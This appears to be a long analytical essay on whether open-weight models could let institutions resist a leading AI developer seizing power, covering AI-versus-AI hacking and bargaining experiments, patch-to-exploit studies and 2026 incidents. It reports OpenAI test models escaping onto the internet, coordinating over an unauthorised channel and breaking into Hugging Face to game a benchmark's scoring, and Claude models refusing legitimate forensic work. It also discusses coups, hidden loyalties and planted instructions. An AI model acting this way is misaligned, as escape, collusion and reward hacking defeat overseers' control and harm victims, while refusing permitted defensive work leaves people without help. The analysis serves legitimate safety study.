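In 2025, the post *It Is Untenable That Near-Future AI Scenario Models Like “AI 2027” …* criticised Kokotajlo and others for leaving open models out of their forecasts. *AI 2027* used the term "open source" once, in passing. The post argued that open models were about a year behind and would give dangerous capabilities to people with fewer scruples than the leading companies, such as terrorists and the North Korean government. Kokotajlo replied that a year was already a long time in AI, and that during an intelligence explosion it would be "so long that it means irrelevance".

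The critic answered that this was not obvious to many AI researchers, and asked for a survey or paper defending it. Kokotajlo conceded that it depended on how fast AI took off and referred to the research behind *AI 2027*. He said he knew of no survey and wouldn't have trusted one, because hardly anyone had thought seriously about the subject. His claim about irrelevance therefore depends on the scenario's assumptions about speed.

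The critic also thought the scenario contradicts itself by treating the same abilities as terrifying in one year and not worth mentioning in the next. In the scenario, a model from early 2028 can plan the release of mirror life, an artificial organism that could destroy the biosphere. If open models lag by one year, anyone could download a model that capable in early 2029.

Kokotajlo, who said he was not confident, answered that large numbers of superintelligent systems would by then be working in the economy and the military. With access to intelligence agencies' data, they would probably find any terrorists who tried to use an open model, and they would know how to limit the damage from any they missed. He thought that in the scenario's darker ending, the leading AI would also attack any rivals that posed a real threat, but he expected few or none to pose one.

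A leader that could find every terrorist with an open model could also find every opposition group with one, which would make it easier to seize power. But this surveillance works only once the leader has deployed its systems widely, with access to the state's data and forces. Before then, people with older models might still be able to stop the leader.

### Followers who copy

One commenter on the post gave a reason to expect followers to keep up. After OpenAI showed that models could learn to reason at length, other developers copied the technique within months, sometimes for less than $5,000. With $4,500 of further training, a small model could compete with frontier models at high-school mathematics, although it remained terrible at almost everything else. Such discoveries are much cheaper to imitate than to make because the leader has already shown that they work.

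Leopold Aschenbrenner had predicted the opposite in *Situational Awareness* (2024), that open models would fall much further behind because the leading companies had stopped publishing their discoveries. In 2025 the critic thought this prediction was not holding up. The lags measured in 2026 are shorter than the one-year lag that both sides of that exchange discussed, so secrecy has not yet stopped followers from copying.

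Copying may get harder if the leader stops selling its best models. Followers learn from a public product what is possible, and can train on its outputs through distillation. They can do neither with a model that is only used inside the company that made it. Francis fears that cheap Chinese open-weight models will undermine the American companies' business, and suggests that the US government could pay for those companies' training runs and keep the full capabilities for itself and its partners. He expects that commercial models would then mostly stagnate. He offers this policy as a defence against foreign rivals, but it would also remove much of what the public's models depend on.

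A developer that has built a good open-weight coding model can also use it to build its next model faster, and so can everyone who downloads it. In the example, a follower might double its pace this way after four months, without help from the leader. But the forecaster Peter Wildeford, whom Mowshowitz quotes, guesses that AI companies use their systems with something like 10,000 times as much computing power as ordinary users, and so can do far more with the same model.

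### Whether institutions set the pace

A lead in AI becomes power only when someone uses it to change what people, organisations or machines do. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) accept that AI will transform society, but argue that how fast people and organisations can change will limit the pace more than how fast capabilities improve. They reject as technological determinism the view that superintelligence would overcome these limits. They want institutions to reform, and consider resilience the most neglected defence against AI's risks.

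In April 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, compared AI to electricity and the internet, which were transformative but not separate species with aims of their own. Later that year, their *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) contrasted this view with *AI 2027* and explained why a middle ground between the two is hard to find.

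If they are right, a 20-point gap on an index might matter little for years. An army would still have to test robots, buy them, train with them and learn to trust them before they could replace soldiers. Meanwhile, open-weight models would improve and opponents could prepare. METR's caveats are also consistent with this view, since it measured well-specified tasks and was uncertain how well the results applied to the wider world.

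But the argument is about how fast society as a whole adopts AI, and a usurper needs only a few institutions to adopt it quickly. A company can use a new model for hacking the day training ends, without waiting for hospitals or schools to change how they work. A head of state can order the security services to adopt AI while courts and legislatures are still writing rules for its use. In that case, slow institutions would delay the people resisting the power grab more than the person attempting it.

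## Controlled tests of stronger AI against weaker AI

Benchmarks test each model separately, so they can't show how often a weaker model would lose to a stronger one. Since 2025, researchers have run some experiments in which AI systems attack, defend against or bargain with one another. Some of these experiments gave both sides the same model, which at least shows how hard each role is when neither side has a stronger model.

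### Defending a computer without breaking it

Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, reported 23 matches between teams of AI agents. Every team used the same model, Claude Sonnet 4. In each match, the two teams received identical computers with security flaws and had 15 minutes to protect their own and break into the other's. The researchers scored each team separately, which gave 46 results:

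| Result | Teams that achieved it |
|---|---|
| Broke into the opponent's computer | 13 (28%) |
| Repaired at least one flaw in their own | 25 (54%) |
| Repaired a flaw and kept all services running | 11 (24%) |
| Did both and kept the opponent out | 7 (15%) |

Defence looks much easier than attack if a team only has to repair one flaw, but the advantage disappears if it also has to keep its services running. Agents often broke something by changing settings unrelated to the flaw. This would matter a lot in a power grab, because a court can't issue orders if its computers are secure but don't work.

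Balassone and colleagues found no significant difference between the attackers' success rate and either of the two stricter measures of defence. They interpret this as near-parity, but 46 results are too few to establish that. The attackers' true success rate could plausibly be between 4 percentage points below and 30 above the rate for the strictest measure. People also had to redirect the agents at times. Alias Robotics, the company behind the study, develops the software that ran the agents, and the paper urges defenders to adopt such software.

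*Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (2025) also matched a model called alias1 against GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 on ten machines. Models succeeded at only 20 to 40 per cent of the attack-and-defence challenges and did even worse at defence, often disrupting the services they were supposed to protect. Today's models are much stronger, so these success rates are out of date.

### A small model against a frontier attacker

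In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026), Alias Robotics had Claude Opus 4.6 attack simulated networks defended by either Opus 4.6 or alias2-mini, the company's own smaller model. Alias2-mini is probably much smaller than the best open-weight models, but like them, it could run on an organisation's own machines.

In the two simplest networks, the attacker had an hour to collect "flags", which are files that prove an intruder got in. In the other two, the researchers counted the computers it took over. The table gives the results for defenders that could protect the whole network:

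| Network | No defender | Opus 4.6 defending | alias2-mini defending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 computers | 6 of 6 flags | 0 | 0 |
| 30 computers | 20 of 30 flags | 0 | 0 |
| Technology company | 11 computers in 4 hours | 6 computers in 12 hours | 11 computers in 5 hours |
| Healthcare provider and government agency | 16 computers in about 48 hours | 0 in 7 hours | 0 in 5 hours |

The small model matched Opus 4.6 in three of the four networks, but not always by defending well. In the 30-computer network, both models kept the intruder out by making every server unreachable. This counted as complete success because the researchers did not require the services to stay up, though it would have failed the stricter 2025 test.

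In the network shared by the healthcare provider and the agency, alias2-mini put its protective rules on the wrong machine and watched the wrong part of the network. The attacker, a frontier model, failed mainly because the organisations already had strong passwords and limits on repeated login attempts, neither of which used AI. But the attacker had needed about 48 hours, over five sessions, to take over the same network when nobody defended it, and the researchers ended the defended runs much sooner, after the attacker stopped making progress.

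The technology company's network had no such protection, so the result depended more on what the defender did. Alias2-mini noticed the intruder after about 20 minutes, whereas Opus 4.6 took about two hours. But alias2-mini failed to change important passwords, and after four hours it locked itself out of its own machine. The attacker took over as many computers as it had with no defender. Opus 4.6 also lost, but it tripled the time the attacker needed, adding eight hours in which people could have disconnected the network or called for help.

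The smaller model could detect an attack but not stop it. It was also a poor attacker, capturing none of the 164 flags in the simpler type of network, while Opus 4.6 captured 67.

Both defenders had advantages that real ones might lack. They knew the layout of the network and had administrators' passwords, and in the two larger simulations they started half an hour before the attacker. But the researchers wrote the defender's instructions for Opus 4.6 and didn't adapt them for alias2-mini. Each result with a defender in the two larger simulations comes from a single run, so a repeat could turn out differently.

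### Repairing software automatically

Defenders can also use AI to repair software before anyone attacks it. DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, tested this in its AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year competition that ended in August 2025. The systems had to find and patch flaws without human help, according to Trail of Bits (2025), a security company whose entry came second.

In the final, seven teams' systems analysed 54 million lines of code containing 70 planted flaws. According to DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*, the systems found 54 (77 per cent) and patched 43 (61 per cent), taking an average of 45 minutes per patch. Each successful task cost about $152. DARPA's written results give 86 and 68 per cent, perhaps because the agency counted fewer planted flaws. In the semi-final a year earlier, the figures were 37 and 25 per cent.

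The systems also found 18 real flaws that the organisers hadn't planted. CyberScoop reported that they patched 11 of the 12 in Java programs but none of the six in C programs. Operating systems and much other critical software are written in C, so this failure matters more than the totals suggest.

Automatic patching looks like a threshold task in this test, because a correct patch works no matter how good the attacker's model is. But the competition had no attacker trying to exploit the flaws first, and in a real conflict, taking 45 minutes to patch a flaw might be too slow.

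All seven teams agreed to publish their systems as open source, according to Cybersecurity Dive, but that doesn't make the systems independent of the leading companies. ARPA-H's *Challenge showcases AI's power to secure America's health care* reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each gave every team $50,000 of credit to use their models in the final. If one of those companies, or a government that controlled it, cut off access, people would have to run the published systems with open-weight models, and the final did not test how well that would work.

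### Whether small models can find what Mythos found

When Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview, it published examples of software flaws the model had found. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort tested small open-weight models on those examples for AISLE, a company that uses AI to look for flaws. All eight models detected a flaw in the operating system FreeBSD, according to a passage quoted in *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found*. One of the models cost 11 cents per million tokens. Another small model worked out the core of a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, a related system.

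But AISLE had first isolated the code that contained each flaw, while Mythos Preview also had to find that code. One commenter on *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found* noted that AISLE's models detected the flaw in 18 of 18 tests, but also reported a problem in 12 of 18 tests where there was none.

That many false alarms would make the models hard to use on a large program. Suppose 10 out of 1,000 pieces of code contain a flaw. The models would flag all 10, along with about 660 of the other 990, so only one alarm in 67 would be real. A defender would need a better model, or many hours of expert work, to find the real flaws among them.

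The security company Semgrep ran a harder test, described in its *Needles and haystacks*. It gave models the whole file and simply asked them to find the vulnerability. It ran three closed models (Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) and two that it classed as open (DeepSeek R1 and Qwen 3.6 Plus) eight times each. In a discussion of *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, the post's author concluded from Semgrep's results that even the frontier models could not identify these flaws without hints. In a follow-up, AISLE rediscovered the simpler FreeBSD flaw with small models, but not the OpenBSD one.

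The models that anyone could use in the spring of 2026, open or closed, could explain flaws like these once someone pointed them out, but struggled to find them. AISLE argues that a good system built around a small model can do much of the searching, and its follow-up gives that some support. But finding a flaw is only part of an attack. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* found that Mythos's clearest advance was in exploiting flaws, and that its practical advantage in finding them was less certain.

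### Turning Firefox's repairs into attacks

If a model mainly needs to know where to look for a flaw, it can learn that from the software developer's own fixes. Mozilla publishes the code of security fixes for its Firefox browser before it sends them to users. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, a study for Epoch AI, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) tested whether the open-weight model GLM-5.3 could take advantage of this delay by turning the fixes into exploits, which are programs that use a flaw to break into a system.

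The researchers tested the six versions of Firefox that were current between 17 September and 26 October 2026. They gave GLM-5.3 the browser, some simple tools and the information public on the day of release. They told it to look for fixes that had not yet reached users, and it then worked without further help, according to KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026).

GLM-5.3 built a working exploit for each of the six. Each exploit could read a file on the computer of anyone who visited a particular web page. An exploit cost about $1,000 in computing, and the fastest attempt took 12 of the 48 hours allowed. Setting up the experiment cost much more, since the researchers spent over $100,000 in total on Firefox. They spent about the same on Google's Chrome browser, which GLM-5.3 failed to break into.

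GLM-5.3 used published fixes, but for the most recent versions it also used a flaw that nobody had published. The researchers reported this flaw to Mozilla, which repaired it on 27 October, so similar attacks should now be harder. No provider's safeguards stopped the experiment. In simulated tests by Fasano and colleagues, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of cases.

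A restricted model had done similar work a few months earlier. In June, *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) examined attacks on flaws that developers have disclosed but that remain unpatched on some devices. Ament and colleagues note that Anthropic showed Mythos could work from Windows security fixes even though the Windows code is not public. By October, anyone with $1,000 and the skill to set up an open-weight model could attempt this kind of attack on Firefox.

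Mozilla had been using the stronger model, Mythos Preview, for months. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) describes flaws the model found, including one that automated testing had missed for years. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April, about as many as in the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. GLM-5.3, a weaker model, still broke into the browser, partly because it exploited the flaws before the fixes reached users.

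Firefox and Chrome now release updates every week. If developers publish fixes at random times during the week and ship them in the next release, users wait an average of three and a half days, longer than the two days Ament and colleagues allowed for an attack. They advise developers to keep security fixes private until they are ready to ship.

Many organisations then take weeks to install an update they already have. The median time companies took to patch critical flaws rose from 32 days in 2024 to 43 days in 2025, according to Verizon figures reported in Axios' *AI is breaking cybersecurity's patch playbook* (2026). An attacker who built an exploit in two days could use it against the median company for about six weeks.

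A usurper would therefore not need its best model to break into courts, newspapers and opposition parties that are slow to install updates. The usurper's opponents could break into a slow ministry in the same way. Better models would help the defenders somewhat, but prompt updates would close many of these openings at little cost.

### Bargaining with a weaker agent

*Project Deal* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a December 2025 experiment in which AI agents traded the belongings of 69 Anthropic employees. Each employee received $100 and told Claude what they wanted to buy and sell. The agents then bargained without consulting them. Anthropic ran four versions of the market at once. In two of them, it randomly gave some employees Opus 4.5, then its best model, and others Haiku 4.5, its smallest.

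For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. The average price was about $20, so having the weaker agent cost people roughly 12 or 13 per cent on each deal. The difference was sometimes much larger, as when a Haiku agent sold a broken bicycle for $38 and an Opus agent sold the same bicycle to the same buyer for $65. People with Opus also completed about two more deals than people with Haiku.

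The people with worse agents didn't seem to notice. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, Opus's deals averaged 4.05 and Haiku's averaged 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred Haiku's, a split that could easily be due to chance. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no significant difference, so people couldn't make up for a weaker model that way.

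The participants were volunteers from one company trading cheap goods with colleagues. They might have checked their deals more carefully if they had been selling a house. But an opposition party that used a weaker agent to negotiate with a government might also fail to realise how much it was giving away.

Larger experiments suggest that the stronger model does not always win. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations over supply contracts between nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. Against a GPT-5.2 seller, replacing a GPT-5.2 buyer with the weaker GPT-5-mini reduced the buyer's share of the gains only from 37.9 to 35.2 per cent. When models from different companies negotiated, the more capable ones did not consistently get larger shares. Alibaba's best Qwen model, though highly capable, kept only 27 per cent of the gains when it sold to other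 companies' models.

In *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), models with more parameters got better prices both as buyers and as sellers, but the seller's model affected the price much more than the buyer's did. When GPT-3.5 was the seller, the discounts obtained by the best and worst buyers differed by only 2.6 percentage points.

Liang and Xu also found that the weakest models accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2 per cent of negotiations, compared with 0.6 per cent for mid-level models and zero for the best ones. These mistakes had little to do with bargaining skill, and an automatic check of whether a contract makes a profit would catch them. A weak agent can therefore avoid its worst losses without a better model, but it would still get a smaller share of many profitable deals.

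Bargaining is an imperfect guide to political persuasion. A buyer can walk away from a bad price, and both sides usually gain from a deal. A soldier deciding whether to believe a general's broadcast may have no such option, and may only need to know whether the broadcast is genuine.

### What a test of a power grab would need

The best evidence for threshold tasks comes from automatic patching and from alias2-mini's early warning of the intruder. A weaker model can also explain a flaw once someone has located it. Active network defence is more like a contest, since the small model was useless in the one simulation where the defender's decisions mattered most. Bargaining is also a contest, though a moderate capability gap often costs the weaker side money without deciding the whole outcome. The Firefox result shows that a weaker attacker can win a contest against a slow defender, even one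 with access to a better model.

None of these tests closely resembles a power grab. The matches of 2025 lasted 15 or 20 minutes and the longest defended simulation lasted 12 hours, whereas a president may spend years weakening the courts. More time could help the attacker find a way in, but it would also give people a chance to notice what was happening and bring in allies.

The targets were mostly simulations too. Real networks contain old, undocumented equipment and staff who need to keep working. Many simulations also lack active defenders. The UK's AI Security Institute found that Mythos could take over simulated company networks if they were "small, weakly defended and vulnerable", according to The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles*. The Firefox experiment used real software, but nobody at Mozilla was trying to stop that attack.

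The two sides also had similar resources, whereas a leading company could run far more copies of its model than its opponents. In the matches between copies of Claude Sonnet 4, the attacker broke in 28 per cent of the time. An attacker with ten times the computing power could attack ten separate organisations at once and, if the attempts were independent, would have a 96 per cent chance of breaking into at least one.

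A more realistic test could ask one team to keep a mock court, newspaper and telephone network running for a week using the best open-weight model. The other team would have the best closed model and ten times as many chips. The organisers would score whether the court could still issue an order, the newspaper could publish it and recipients could tell it was genuine.

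## Incidents of 2026 in which defenders had the weaker models

In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, which had to defend itself against AI stronger than its own. Neither company had planned this, and neither knew that OpenAI's models were responsible until a week after the attack ended. Three months earlier, Anthropic had tried to put defenders ahead of attackers by restricting its best hacking model, Claude Mythos Preview, to organisations it chose.

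### The intrusion at Hugging Face

OpenAI ran its models on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which models find and exploit software flaws, to measure how well they could hack. It reduced their safeguards for the test. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), most of the attack came from an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, a model of comparable scale that went on sale the same month, played a smaller part.

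The dates below come from OpenAI's account, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company's later timeline quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), and Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026).

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees models reach the internet without permission, but the staff who handle later problems don't learn how serious this is |
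| 5 July | OpenAI's security staff respond to an outage that the models have caused, then make repairs and let testing resume |
| 9 July | First recorded action of the campaign against Hugging Face |
| 13 July | Last recorded action |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion without knowing who was behind it |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask about its own data |
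| 19 July | An alarm at OpenAI prompts an investigation |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its models to the intrusion |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible |

METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, later examined the models' behaviour at OpenAI's request. Forlini reports that they found about 1,200 agents, or running copies of the models, had exchanged 70,000 messages through a channel OpenAI had not authorised. About 700 joined the attack. Hugging Face recovered a record of about 17,600 actions. Most failed, but the agents got into dozens of its servers and took credentials for internal systems. The only customer content they opened was five datasets that seemed connected to the benchmark, and Hugging Face found no tampering with the public models it hosts.

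Hugging Face noticed and stopped the intrusion by OpenAI's models before OpenAI knew about it. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI learned that it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials and found that Hugging Face had already cancelled them.

### What the open-weight model did

Some news reports credited GLM-5.2, the Chinese open-weight model, with detecting the attack (e.g. Perrigo, 2026, *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI*; Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*). Hugging Face itself wrote that an AI system that sorts security alerts had flagged the intrusion, but it did not say which model that system used. It mentioned GLM-5.2 only as the model it used for the analysis that followed.

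The alarm detected signs of an attack but rated them too low and didn't alert the staff on call, which delayed the company's response, according to ZenML's *Forensic Analysis of an Autonomous AI Agent Security Breach* (2026). Once the security team got involved, it shut down the part of the service that the agents had entered through and cut off their access to the internal network.

Investigators used GLM-5.2 to analyze the record the agents left behind. They had to separate real damage from decoys and failed attempts, and list every password and key the agents had touched so that staff could replace them. They first tried Anthropic's Opus and Fable models, which refused much of the work. They then ran a compressed version of GLM-5.2 on Hugging Face's own machines. The company estimates that AI analysis took hours instead of the usual days. The agents had disguised much of their activity,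 and GLM-5.2 helped decipher most of it. ZenML reports that this revealed about four times as many stolen secrets as investigators had first found. If they had missed the rest, an attacker might have come back with keys that still worked.

GLM-5.2 neither prevented the intrusion nor identified the attacker. On 16 July, Hugging Face could not tell whether the agents ran on a closed or an open model, and it found out only because OpenAI told it.

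Hugging Face also could not fully determine from the logs why the agents had attacked. It inferred that they were trying to steal the benchmark's solutions. METR and Redwood, which had about 1,300 transcripts from OpenAI that included the models' private reasoning, found that the agents already knew how to produce the answers. They had attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring system worked, so that they could trick it. A victim can often work out from its own records what an attacker did, but the developer may hold the evidence of why. This matters especially for secret loyalties, because a developer that had planted one would have a strong reason to keep such transcripts private.

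### Capability and independence

This work required a fairly capable model. GLM-5.2's developer had released it only about a month before the attack, and earlier open-weight models might not have been good enough. According to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026), the company Graphistry, which had tested several open-weight models, said GLM-5.2 was the first it would recommend for a "frontier-like" experience in cybersecurity.

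Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 instead of Claude because GLM-5.2 would do the work, not because it was more capable. CAISI's tests found Anthropic's best public model stronger at most things. The safety nonprofit SaferAI saw the same contrast in its tests, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or potentially dangerous biology tasks, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking benchmark.

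The developer of a closed model can remove this advantage at any time. By the time of its first public statement, OpenAI (2026) had admitted Hugging Face to a programme that lets approved defenders use its models for security work. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, both OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using the models that are best at exploiting flaws. If Hugging Face had registered with one of them in advance, a closed model might have done the analysis as well or better. David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's adviser on AI, argued more generally that American companies should not restrict their models on tasks that Chinese models handle easily.

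Even if a provider's models refused fewer requests, the defender would still depend on the provider, which decides who counts as a defender, can withdraw access, and receives whatever the defender sends. Hugging Face ran GLM-5.2 itself, and counted it as a separate benefit that no attack data or stolen credentials left its own systems. The benefit was larger than the company realised at the time, because asking an OpenAI model for help would have meant sending evidence about the attack to the company whose models had carried it out.

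OpenAI didn't know this either, and didn't want to obstruct the investigation. But a developer trying to seize power could read the investigators' questions to learn how much they knew, cut off their access to its model, or have the model mislead them. For anyone investigating that developer, an open-weight model that trails by four months may be more useful than the developer's own model, even if it will never catch up. A rival company's closed model could also work if the rival was willing to help and the developer had no power over the rival.

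An independent model can still give bad answers, because a suspect could plant instructions in its files to mislead any AI that reads them. NIST, the US standards agency that includes CAISI, found GLM-5.2 potentially more resistant to such hijacking than the other Chinese open-weight models it had evaluated. An attacker who could test instructions on a private copy of the weights might still find some that work.

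### Delangue's argument and the reply

Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, told Forlini that the incident held a broad lesson: attackers ignore safeguards, so defenders need the same capabilities, and open models are the quickest way to get them to everyone. His company had been able to respond "without asking anyone's permission". On 27 July, dozens of companies led by Nvidia announced an alliance to develop open-source AI tools for defence. They argued that defenders are slower to respond when they can't run and adapt advanced AI on their own machines.

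The US government had reportedly been considering a ban on leading Chinese models. In *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*, Sherman (2026) pointed out that such a ban would have left Hugging Face with only the American models that had refused to help. He accepted that Chinese models could contain hidden flaws, but wanted policymakers to test how useful a model is for defence, whatever its country of origin.

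Delangue also claimed that the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI called this overstated because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, and a hospital can't adapt that fast. He therefore thinks developers should not publish the weights of models with dangerous capabilities. A security consultant told Axios that hackers on Russian-language forums were already discussing how easily they could get GLM-5.2 to help them. OpenAI expects open-source models to soon reach capabilities comparable to those of its escaped models.

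Papadatos's argument is stronger in the hospital's case. Hugging Face could switch models during a crisis because it had the hardware and people who knew how to use it. A hospital has neither, so it may lose more from criminals' use of GLM-5.2 than it gains from being able to download the model.

The comparison is different for a power grab by the leading actor, because the leader already has a better model than GLM-5.2. Withholding open weights would not slow its attack and would deprive its opponents of a tool. The attacker would still have the advantage of speed, since a leading AI company could change its methods much faster than a court or a ministry could change its defences.

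The incident was also far milder than an attempt to seize power would be. The agents had no political aim and seem to have avoided doing damage. Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face noted that they ran every destructive command to the company's cloud service only as a simulation (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*). An attacker who wanted to silence a newspaper would have run those commands for real. OpenAI then admitted what had happened, contributed to Hugging Face's report and gave outside investigators its records. The defence might have gone much worse against a developer that denied everything and tried again.

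Hugging Face advises others to choose a capable model, test it and have it running before an attack. One reader of its disclosure asked whether organisations without expensive hardware could do the same. Another replied that four of Nvidia's small Spark computers would be enough to run GLM-5.2. If so, many newspapers and opposition parties could afford the hardware, though they would also need security logs worth analysing and someone able to check the model's conclusions.

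### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

The attacker at Hugging Face had the stronger model by accident, whereas Anthropic chose who could use Mythos Preview. At first, only its own staff and a few outside customers had access. Anthropic then extended access to the partners in a programme called Project Glasswing, including Apple, Google, Amazon's cloud business and JPMorgan Chase. The partners were to find and fix flaws in important software before attackers had a model that could exploit them.

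If Anthropic later cut off a Glasswing partner, the flaws that partner had already fixed would stay fixed. The fixes also help outsiders such as courts and newspapers, which run software made by Apple and Google. But many of these outsiders' weaknesses lie in their own old or badly configured systems, which Glasswing's partners have no reason to check.

How much protection the partners gained depends on how far ahead Mythos Preview was. Epoch AI's June review found the model's clearest advance in exploiting flaws and estimated that this ability was about seven months ahead of the previous trend. Reports on GLM-5.2 are consistent with this. *New Chinese Open-Weight AI Model On Par With Mythos* (Asokan, 2026) cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that GLM-5.2 had matched Mythos at finding bugs, while CAISI found it well behind at exploiting them. eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight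 Cybersecurity AI* advised companies to try the model for supervised security work but not to treat it as a replacement for Mythos.

If Mythos Preview was seven months early in April, closed models would otherwise have reached its level in about November. Open-weight models trailing them by the four to seven months AISI had measured would have followed between March and June 2027. GLM-5.3 came close much sooner. Z.ai announced it in mid-August and withheld the weights for about two weeks. In the autumn the model built its attacks on Firefox, though it still trailed Mythos Preview. Mozilla put the best open-weight model as of 1 September only two points behind Fable 5 in general capability. Less than two months earlier, Fable 5 had refused to help Hugging Face.

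Glasswing therefore gave its partners a head start of about four to five months over anyone who downloaded GLM-5.3. Anthropic had warned that securing the world's infrastructure might take years.

### Mythos and the risk of a coup

Mythos also made the hacking involved in one kind of AI-enabled coup look less speculative. Forethought had described a route in which plotters hack an army's autonomous weapons during a constitutional crisis, disabling some and taking control of others. They might not have to defeat the whole army, because past coups have succeeded with few troops when the plotters timed them well and kept other forces from intervening. The route doesn't require superintelligence, but it does depend on armies relying heavily on autonomous weapons. A model that can carry out long attacks by itself also reduces the number of experts the plotters need, and so the number of people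 who might refuse or give them away.

Those who took this risk seriously saw Glasswing as a useful precedent. If the people who run critical systems get each new hacking capability first, plotters have less time to use it against unprepared targets. AI companies and infrastructure operators also get used to working together before an emergency requires them to act fast and trust one another.

The drawback is that a private company decided, without any agreed rules, which institutions were important enough to protect first. Voters have no say in its decisions. Plotters would have good reason to pressure such a company or get their own people into it, since they could then gain access themselves and delay their opponents' access.

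Glasswing is weakest if the danger comes from Anthropic or a government that has taken control of it. The partners use Anthropic's model to search for flaws, so a model with a hidden loyalty could leave some unreported. There is no sign that Anthropic has built a hidden loyalty into its model, but the partners would need another developer's model to check. If GLM-5.2 really matched Mythos at finding bugs, they have had an open-weight model for this since June.

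Publishing the weights of Mythos Preview in April would have ended that dependence immediately, but it would also have armed criminals before anyone had repaired any flaws. Restricting access avoided this, but institutions that Anthropic had not admitted to the programme, such as courts or opposition parties, had to wait until about September for a model they could run themselves that came close to Mythos Preview at turning flaws into attacks. If the leader had acted in the summer, they would have had only GLM-5.2, which could help them look for flaws and investigate an intrusion.

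Other countries face the same problem, because a state that relies on an American company's model to protect its networks also depends on the US government. When Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after the US order in June, any foreign ministry that had built its defences around them would have had to make do with models it could run on its own machines.

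## What happens to model weights after release

A foreign ministry that lost access to Fable 5 in June 2026 could have switched to an open-weight model only if it could get a copy and had computers able to run it. Copies are very hard to eliminate, but suitable computers are much scarcer, and a hostile government can do more to restrict access to them.

### Why nobody can take weights back

Weights are a file, so a copy works as well as the original and runs without any connection to the developer. AISI points out that once a developer publishes weights, it permanently loses the ability to monitor users, ban them or withdraw the model. AISI considers this a lasting risk of misuse but also sees a benefit, because no provider can change or discontinue a model that people run themselves. Legal terms are a weak substitute for control. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025)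 mentions that Meta's licence prohibited military use, but people allegedly used its models for Chinese military purposes anyway.

Developers can also lose control of weights they never meant to publish. In February 2023, Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model only to researchers it had approved. In early March, someone posted them as a torrent. Users download a torrent in pieces from one another, so there was no central copy for Meta to delete.

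In April 2024, a Microsoft team published a language model called WizardLM-2 and deleted it within hours. The team said it had forgotten a required test for toxic output, according to Android Authority. By then, several people had downloaded the model and uploaded it again, 404 Media reported in *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test*. In July 2026, a user called alpindale was still offering the most advanced version under the title *WizardLM 2 8x22B*, and people had downloaded it 9,808 times in the previous month.

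Users downloaded the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Hugging Face over 6 million times in the month before its developer, Runway, removed it at the end of August 2024, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024). Researchers had found links to child abuse images in the data used to train it. Runway told reporters only that it was retiring models it no longer maintained (ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*). The model and hundreds of variants remained on Civitai, another site for sharing models. By 7 September, someone had put a replacement copy on Hugging Face, and Hugging Face's *SD v1.5* page showed 2.36 million downloads for it in November 2025.

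Models banned from one site can reappear on another. Under pressure from payment companies, Civitai banned models designed to imitate real people. Users then uploaded over 5,000 of them to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*.

In these cases a company stopped distributing a model, but no government tried to track down every copy. The files were also much smaller than those of today's best open models. Stable Diffusion 1.5 fits on a memory stick, whereas Kimi K3 is 1.56 terabytes and would take about 35 hours to download at 100 megabits per second. Far fewer people will keep a copy of Kimi K3, but it still fits on a single hard drive, and one surviving copy is enough to make more.

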